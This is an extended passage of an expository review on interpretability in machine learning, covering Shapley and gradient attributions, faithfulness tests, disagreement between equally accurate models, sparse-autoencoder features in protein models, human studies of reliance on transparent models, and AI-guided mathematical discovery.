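Age adds 10 points if it is included first and 26 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. Blood pressure adds 4 points if it is included first and 20 if second, so its Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between the patient's risk and the reference person's.

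If the reference person is instead as old as the patient but has normal blood pressure, the starting risk is 20%. Age now scores 0 and blood pressure 20, although only the reference person has changed, not the patient or the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function *x*₁*x*₂ and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions like the choice of reference.

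Analysts also disagree about what it means for an input to be absent. They can replace it with values from other people, but this may produce combinations that never occur, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight. Or they can average over people who have the same values for the inputs that are present, but then an input the model doesn't use can still receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey report that each approach has supporters among statisticians, and ask researchers to state which version they computed.

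Computing Shapley values exactly means considering all 2^*d* subsets of a model's *d* inputs, or about a million subsets for 20 inputs. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, except for tree-based models, which have a faster exact method.

Saliency maps require much less computation. For each pixel, the program computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel's brightness, and displays the results as a heat map. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1. Raising *x* from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034, so a saliency map would make this input look unimportant. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a reference input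 to the actual one and multiplying by the distance. With 0 as the reference, it gives 0.993 here, but a different reference can change the result.

Saliency maps also don't show how the network uses the pixels it responds to. Rudin prints two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

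### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation seems to a person. A radiologist may approve of a map that highlights the lungs even though the network used the edge of the image.

Researchers usually can't look up the correct explanation of a black box, so they measure faithfulness indirectly:

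- They delete inputs in order of their scores. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall faster than when they delete inputs at random. But an image full of grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.
- They delete the top-scoring inputs from the whole dataset and train the model again. This removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it is expensive and produces a new model that may work differently from the one they wanted to explain.
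- They replace the network's weights with random numbers. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing what the network learned. One method, guided backpropagation, failed this check on standard image classifiers.
- They plant a shortcut, such as a word that gives away the answer, and confirm that the model uses it. They then check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top.

These measures often disagree, and Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. The planted shortcut is the most convincing of these tests because the researchers know the answer, but a method that finds an obvious shortcut may still miss a subtle one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that the established measures typically need known attributions, artificial data or a single model, which limits their use on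 real problems. DeGrave and colleagues had a better test for their question. They swapped the side markers that the saliency maps had highlighted and confirmed that the markers affected the predictions.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equal to the model, and people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

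An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to defendants' COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these datasets, so a formula can use race to reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. She would rather call such formulas "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

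The argument is sound for a formula meant to replace the whole model, but weaker against partial explanations. For example, "For this patient, raising blood pressure by 10 points raises the predicted risk by 3 points" can be exactly true without replacing the model, because it applies only to that patient. Such an explanation can be correct within its scope, but in practice it is hard to stop people from applying it more widely.

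### Limits on what attributions reveal

A positive attribution does not reliably show that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not reliably show that the input has no effect, although people often read the scores this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

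A model whose only input is age illustrates the difficulty. Completeness requires the score for age to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average. If both are 30%, age scores zero, even if the predicted risk rises by two points a year around the patient's age. Another model could also predict 30% for this patient but have the risk fall by two points a year around that age, with its predictions at distant ages adjusted to keep the average at 30%. Age scores zero in both models, so nobody could use the score to tell them apart.

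Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works in general. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, provided the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as neural networks are. If a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether a model is rising or falling, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

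A worst case may be rare, so the team also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, moved one input at a time up or down by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether a higher input would raise the output and detecting whether the input mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

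Shapley values still correctly divide up the difference from a reference group, but people go wrong when they use them to answer another question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. They recommend testing how a model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again, many times if necessary. A doctor who wants to know whether higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk can enter a higher number.

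### Accurate models with different explanations

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Using only one method doesn't remove the disagreement, because equally good models can have different explanations.

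In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared pairs of models' SHAP feature rankings on cases where all five models predicted the same class. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated as high-risk, the leading factor was prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

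The logistic regression was 79% accurate, compared with about 82% for the others, which might explain part of its disagreement with them. But the tree-based models were within a percentage point of one another in accuracy, and their rankings still had an average correlation of only 0.68. Thackshanaramana also found that retraining XGBoost with a new random seed left the rankings unchanged. This is weak evidence of stability, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the retrained models were probably identical.

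Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report the opposite result. In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable under retraining in 68%. They also proved that some instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that confirms each step of a formal argument. Suppose a borrower's income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, and one good model relies mostly on income while another relies mostly on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. No method can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two inputs unranked relative to each other.

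Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the order of the features isn't clear. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. It is less useful to a borrower who was refused a loan, since the average describes a collection of models and only one of them was used to decide.

More data can bring different models' explanations closer together. In *Can we Agree?* (2023), Poiret, Grigis and colleagues compared the three best models on each of five datasets and found that SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 cases. On three of the datasets, the explanations moved closer to a consensus as the sample grew. Thackshanaramana argues that if the inputs interact, the gap between trees and linear models will persist however much data there is, because a linear formula can't represent, for instance,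 blood pressure mattering more in old age. The two claims are compatible, because more data only makes it clearer which formula fits best within a class of models. Explanations of neural networks can also vary with the random starting weights. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), networks with different starting weights often had markedly different attributions even when they predicted the same class.

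Each of these explanations could be faithful to its own model. Their disagreement matters little when the aim is to find a fault in one particular model, but they can't all be right about what causes people to reoffend or fall ill.

### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

Scientists who explain a model in order to learn about nature usually try to make the model more reliable and the explanation more faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that perfecting both would not be enough. Scientists measure reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so neither can show that the model works the way nature does.

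The saliency maps for the COVID-19 networks highlighted side markers and patches of lung in exactly the same way. Researchers knew the markers were irrelevant because they knew how radiologists label images, and they could not have learned this from the maps.

Testing a model in new hospitals can miss a shortcut that works in all of them, as a patient's sex might. Oh and Jin use posture as an example. If sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones, no test record can distinguish a model that detects posture from one that detects disease. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish them, but none will turn up by chance. A researcher has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require already knowing something about the disease or the hospital.

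Oh and Jin then remove the misleading feature. They consider two models that match nature on every possible input. One works by the same steps as nature and the other by different steps, just as two programs can sort every list correctly by different procedures. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happened to have the first model would form a true belief about nature's mechanism, but only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief if she had had the second.

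A scientist could try to avoid this by building known causes into the model from the start. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the scientist's assumptions, not from the explanation. They accept that reliability is enough for believing a prediction, and that explanations can suggest hypotheses if theory or experiments support taking them seriously. In knot theory, for example, mathematicians used gradients to find a promising relationship and then proved it.

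The argument seems logically sound, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive. A network's successful predictions rule out every mechanism whose predictions would have failed, and so make the remaining ones more likely. They can't favour one remaining mechanism over another, and in biology there may be many. The argument's scope is also limited, because Oh and Jin themselves say that scientists wouldn't normally publish a mechanism based on an attribution alone.

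Oh had been more optimistic two years earlier. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compared opaque models to human experts, who often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately. People trust such experts because of their record. By analogy, Oh argued, an approximate explanation could yield scientific knowledge if researchers stated its limits and tested what it suggested. Oh described a cycle in which researchers form a hypothesis from a model's behaviour, test it by experiment, and use the result to choose better ways to interpret the model.

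Both papers require experiments, so their practical advice is similar, but they differ on what produces the knowledge. In 2024 Oh treated explanation methods as active participants in creating knowledge, and justified them by the success of the whole cycle. In 2026 Oh and Jin considered the parts of the cycle separately and attributed any knowledge of mechanism to the theory and experiments. They held that an explanation needs evidence from outside the model even to count as a serious hypothesis. The later view is more convincing, because a record of good decisions is a reason to trust an expert's next decision, but not the expert's inaccurate account of how they made it.

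### Features inside protein and genome networks

Attribution methods score a model's inputs. Other researchers examine the numbers inside the network, which is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the list of numbers *x* from one layer and converts it into a much longer list *h*, in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild *x* from *h*. *PairSAE* (2026) gives a common form:

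*h* = σ(*Ex* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and σ is a function that prevents negative entries in *h*, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few entries of *h* active. Each entry of *h* is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing.

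Biologists have applied this to protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) expands 320 numbers per amino acid into 10,240 features and looks for ones that match the protein's local shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to a model of the human genome, comparing features with known sites on chromosome 14 where transcription factors, proteins that control gene activity, attach to the DNA.

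*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts protein structures and answers questions about what proteins do. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal representation of proteins, using 104 million amino acids. They compared the autoencoders' features with Swiss-Prot, a curated database of what is known about each protein. The comparison covered 100,000 proteins, 562 properties of individual amino acids and 8,714 properties of whole proteins. In the version of the model that predicts protein functions, 13.7% of the features matched a recorded property closely enough to get a label. Most of the labeled features responded to a few amino acids in each member of a particular protein family.

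Because there are more than 9,000 properties, some features will match one by accident. The researchers therefore put an untrained set of features through the same procedure, and 1.1% got a label. The real features were about twelve times as likely to match, so chance can't explain most of the result.

The researchers also tested whether the features preserved the information the model needed. They replaced the model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and had the model predict the functions of 300 proteins that the autoencoder hadn't trained on. The F1 score fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, so the features together keep nearly everything the model uses for this task. The test doesn't establish that the model uses any particular feature. To establish that, the researchers would have to remove one feature at a time and see which answers changed.

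Swiss-Prot is evidence from outside the model, but it isn't fully independent, because the model learned to predict some of the properties being compared. These are terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions. Some features may therefore match because training taught the model the labels. Oh and Jin observe that comparing features with known facts tests an explanation only if the model has already captured those facts. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses biological annotations in training the autoencoder itself, which should make the features easier to name. It also makes a match less surprising, because the training steers features towards known concepts.

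More than 86% of the features in *RumiFold* have no label. They may correspond to biology that Swiss-Prot doesn't record, to patterns that help prediction but have no biological meaning, or to imperfections in the autoencoder. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a larger protein model, all of which were labelled by a looser standard. GPT-5 agents wrote a description of each feature and assigned 2,984 of them to sites where other molecules bind. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost any pattern, so a description is much weaker evidence of biological meaning than a match under a fixed rule.

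A match with a database can confirm only what biologists already know. If an unlabelled feature responds to the same five amino acids across a family of proteins, it might mark an undiscovered binding site. To find out, biologists would have to alter those amino acids in the laboratory and test whether the protein still binds.

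## Whether people catch more errors when they can see the model

A readable model helps people catch errors only if they look at it and notice what is wrong. Doctors did this with the pneumonia model and engineers with the New York manhole data, but neither case had a comparison group. In controlled experiments, researchers show a model's workings to some people and hide them from others, then compare how well each group corrects the model's mistakes. Most of these experiments have found little or no benefit from seeing the model's workings, though participants nearly always judged one case at a time.

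### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most with a model's help. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and it was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model.

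The clear two-feature model was a formula that anyone could work through:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the eight-feature model and chose the test apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came from what people could see, not from the quality of the advice.

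After practicing on ten apartments, each participant evaluated twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. One of them, which the researchers had invented, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million.

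In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The average error of these guesses differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But on ordinary apartments, this group followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. The accuracy of final estimates differed by at most about $16,000 between groups, roughly 1% of the average price. On average, participants would have done better on these apartments by copying the model's price.

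On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model corrected the model's estimate less than people with a black box did. The average estimate in the clear two-feature group was $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. That apartment was invented, so its true price is unknown, but the other unusual apartment was real and had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. People with a clear model made larger errors on it than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

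### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment's odd layout. People may also have stuck close to the guess they had just written down of what the model would predict. Those who could calculate the prediction from the formula had guessed high, while those with a black box had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout.

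In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model. In the fourth, half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Neither experiment asked people to guess the model's prediction. All four experiments used the three-bathroom apartment, so their results are easy to compare. The last column, calculated from the paper's test statistics, gives the gap between the clear and black-box groups in standard deviations.

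| Experiment | Set-up | How much less people corrected a clear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | Own estimates first | 0.01 |
| 4 | No warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | Warning | 0.00 |

The gap in the first experiment was about $37,000 on a $1.5 million apartment, so the harm from a visible formula is modest, although it appeared in three experiments. More importantly, the formula never helped people correct the model. The gap returned in the fourth experiment without the guessing step, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. The warning also improved estimates in both groups. With the warning, the gap on an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, was 0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

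In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the least able to guess the model's predictions. Their own price estimates were the least accurate and, for ordinary apartments, the furthest from the model's. An EBM with thirty plots could similarly overwhelm a doctor diagnosing one patient, even if each plot is easy to read.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

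*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Even a faithful account of how the model reached its answer usually doesn't let the person do this.

In one of their examples, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

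The same kind of help fails when people check how an AI has labeled a film review. Suppose the AI labels a review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Predictions of reoffending are even harder to check, because nothing in a defendant's record can establish what the person will do.

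When people can check the answers, even a poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and classify the other images themselves:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The pair does better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

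Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together performed better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the apartment study, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

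A newer experiment shows why that judgement is difficult. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors. With an explanation written by a language model, they recovered from 47.5%, and they also agreed more often with its correct answers. This seems to fit the theory, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. But Fok and Weld had classed the written explanations in an earlier logical-reasoning experiment as *not* allowing verification. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could classify explanations before seeing the results. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring directly how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

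This measure is needed because explanations can improve people's scores without improving their judgement. A person who always agrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time will score 80% and catch none of its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice with explanations raised the share of cases in which people correctly followed or overruled the AI from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants became more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

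### Clinicians and other experts

In one study, biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate despite their medical training, even when the models came with explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians who were diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. With an ordinary model and image-based explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. Systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations added, the loss was still 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which gives the number of clinicians as 457.

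University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the AI's explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this evidence of the model's flaw on the screen, but it made little difference to their diagnoses.

In studies without deliberate bias, explanations have had small or uncertain effects on experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma, from 66.2% to 72.3%, but explanations produced no significant further gain. In a later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations did produce a significant further gain, from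 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them and 34 did better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

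The most favourable recent result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

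Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists assess whether it was right. Their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw the bare diagnosis (25.0% when the brief accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't). The corresponding rates for those who saw the list of five diagnoses were much higher, at 63.3% and 80.0%. So the reasoning was safer than the list, but it didn't clearly help radiologists reject more errors than the bare diagnosis did.

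Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The benefit of the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases in which the format could matter. The written reasoning also doesn't show the model's internal workings, and may not describe how GPT-4 reached its answer.

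### Trust without seeing inside

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, which is a stronger conclusion than the one drawn from these experiments. On this view, trusting a model means expecting it to meet a stated requirement, such as a certain error rate on a certain kind of patient. Someone who can run the model freely on any data can measure whether it meets the requirement, so they don't need to see inside it. Doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

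Shen accepts that reading may be enough for a simple model with a simple requirement. It isn't enough for complex models, just as programmers still test code they have read. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users of a program, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Shen therefore considers the ability to run a model both necessary and sufficient for trust in most real problems.

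The experiments support the claim that interpretability isn't sufficient, since people who could see the whole formula still accepted a bad price. The claim that running the model is sufficient is weaker, because a tester also needs the right answers to compare with the outputs. For the asthma rule, hospital records didn't contain those answers, and doctors recognised the danger by reading the model. Shen allows that people sometimes lack the data for a direct test and have to rely on indirect evidence, which can include knowledge of how a model works. The argument works best where somebody can state the requirement precisely and test it.

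A defender of readable models can also object that the participants in the apartment study were nothing like scientists auditing a model. They were laypeople who did the task in a single short session and received between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of their accuracy. An auditor may have months, can try any input, and is looking for faults in the model as a whole. The researchers' own work supports this objection, because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartments that fooled their participants. DeGrave and colleagues also followed up their saliency maps with experiments, whereas the clinicians in the 2023 experiment saw irrelevant features highlighted and carried on. Fok and Weld limit their theory to single decisions and think explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits.

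Technical training alone doesn't solve the problem, however. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, data scientists over-trusted and misused both SHAP and a program for fitting GAMs. The case for auditors otherwise rests mainly on success stories. A fair test would be to plant known faults in a model, give it to several teams of scientists for a few weeks, and let only half of the teams see inside it.

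### Working practices

The evidence favours separating the audit of a model from its everyday use. People with time and relevant knowledge should read the model before anyone relies on it, and look for faults that affect many cases. Someone using it to decide a single case may do better with less information on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them, though they didn't test this.

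Warnings about unusual cases have better support, since the fourth apartment experiment tested them. A laboratory could have a second program compare each new case with the training data and flag rare combinations of inputs. These flags would probably work less well than the warnings in the experiment, because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. The program also wouldn't catch a bias that affects a common group, such as patients over 80.

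It is less clear that people should always give their own estimate before they see the model's. Doing so removed the clear model's disadvantage in the third experiment, and it makes people look at the case itself. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had little effect afterwards. *Justified or Just Convincing?* also notes that measures to make people think before they accept an answer have reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. Asking for an estimate first is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer would be worse than rejecting a right one.

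Where possible, a team should ask for output that someone can check, as with the route through the maze. A system that answers a factual question can quote the relevant passage from a trusted source, and one that proposes a design can supply the load calculation. If nobody can check individual answers, the team has to compare the model's record with its reviewers' record. Participants in the apartment study made ordinary estimates worse by departing from the model, and GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. When the model has the better record, reviewers should spend their time on flagged cases and leave most others alone.

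The team should also test the reviewers by planting errors and counting separately how many wrong outputs they accept and how many correct ones they reject. If 20 of 200 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

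## Opaque models whose suggestions are proved or tested by other means

A proof establishes a theorem whether the idea came from a lucky guess or a neural network. The philosopher Eamon Duede builds on this point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, using an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself. If the output only suggests a claim, which they then justify by separate means, they don't need to know how the network produced it.

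The network's suggestions still have to be good enough to be worth pursuing. In Duede's view, a strong test record is a fair reason to spend months on a conjecture, but it usually doesn't meet a discipline's standard for accepting one. He thinks opacity does matter in protein structure prediction, because the predictions are themselves the findings.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that don't change when someone rearranges the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature σ, a whole number. Others, such as the hyperbolic volume, come from a non-Euclidean geometry of the space around the knot. The two kinds belong to different branches of mathematics, and in 2021 hardly any results connected them.

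Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe how a team from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney found a connection:

1. The mathematicians guessed that a knot's geometry might be related to its signature, and the team assembled the invariants of a large number of knots.
2. A neural network learned to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. Duede gives its accuracy on held-out knots as about 78%, against 25% by chance. This was evidence that a pattern existed, but not of what it was.
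3. The team used gradients to find out which inputs the network was most sensitive to. Three numbers stood out. A second network that received only these three was almost as accurate as the first.
4. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. More exactly, they proposed that |2σ − slope| is always less than *c*₁ vol + *c*₂, where vol is the volume and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants.
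5. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that violated it, using braids of a special form.
6. They brought in another invariant that the gradients had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius, and proved a corrected version.

The three numbers describe a torus, the surface of a tube around the knot. The meridian is a loop around the tube, and the longitude is a loop along it. Each loop corresponds to a displacement on the flattened surface. The longitude's displacement, λ, is a real number, and the meridian's, μ, is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. The natural slope is the real part of λ/μ. For example, if μ were 1 + *i* and λ were 8, λ/μ would be 4 − 4*i* and the slope would be 4, so the signature should be near 2.

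The slope also has a geometric meaning. A straight line that leaves the meridian at right angles eventually meets it again. By then it has travelled along one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and this multiple is the slope.

The final theorem is that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

The injectivity radius, inj(*K*), is roughly the size of the largest ball that fits around every point of the space without overlapping itself. Halving it makes the permitted gap eight times as large, so the theorem is only a weak constraint on knots with a tiny injectivity radius. Davies and colleagues report that the radius is rarely very small in practice. Their data show that *c* must be at least 0.23392, and they think it may be no more than 0.3. The proof is in a separate mathematical paper, *The signature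 and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021).

The failed conjecture shows why the proof was necessary. It had passed tests on datasets drawn from different distributions, and it would probably have passed more tests of the same kind. The mathematicians refuted it by deliberately constructing knots that violated it.

The proof doesn't mention the network. If someone discovered that leakage had inflated the 78%, the theorem would still be true.

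Duede rejects the possible objection that the gradients gave a look inside the network and that its opacity therefore mattered. In Duede's view, the gradients concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque, and the team could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. That would have been slow, because 20 inputs give 1,140 possible sets of three, and Davies and colleagues say that training a model took up to several hours. So the gradients did not justify the result, but they made the discovery much more practical. The earlier objections to attributions matter little here, because a misleading gradient would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time without producing a false theorem.

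The same project also produced a suggestion that the team could not prove, about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are important in the study of symmetry. A network helped the mathematicians find a way to compute these polynomials by splitting a large graph into two parts, and they proved that one particular way of splitting it always works. They suspected that every splitting of this type works, and found no exceptions when they checked about three million graphs by computer. They published the claim as a conjecture because these checks don't prove it for all graphs.

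### The four-colour theorem

People proved the knot theorem by ordinary reasoning that other mathematicians could read. Some proofs are too long to read in full. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and checked them with a computer, which ran continuously for over a month. Duede and Kevin Davey put the number of cases at 1,834 in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, while Yu and Jia (2025) put it at 1,936 in *Truth Without Comprehension*. Either way, nobody could go through the whole calculation by hand.

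In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly an experimental science. Belief in the theorem depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true outputs. This is a claim about equipment, so nobody can establish it by pure reasoning.

Duede and Davey agree with the philosopher Tyler Burge's reply. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning will use it without first testing her memory. Her conclusion rests on the reasoning she remembers, and her proof includes no premise about the reliability of her memory. In Burge's view, Appel and Haken relied on their computer in the same way. It carried out the reasoning they would have done themselves, and at any point they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. They would have lost their justification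 if they had learned that the machine was faulty, but they didn't need to prove beforehand that it was reliable.

Both sides accept that people know the theorem, so they mostly disagree about what kind of knowledge it is. Tymoczko's premise is hard to avoid entirely, since programmers test their programs, and Duede and Davey agree that they have to. But Burge's comparison also requires that somebody know what procedure the program follows, which matters for neural networks.

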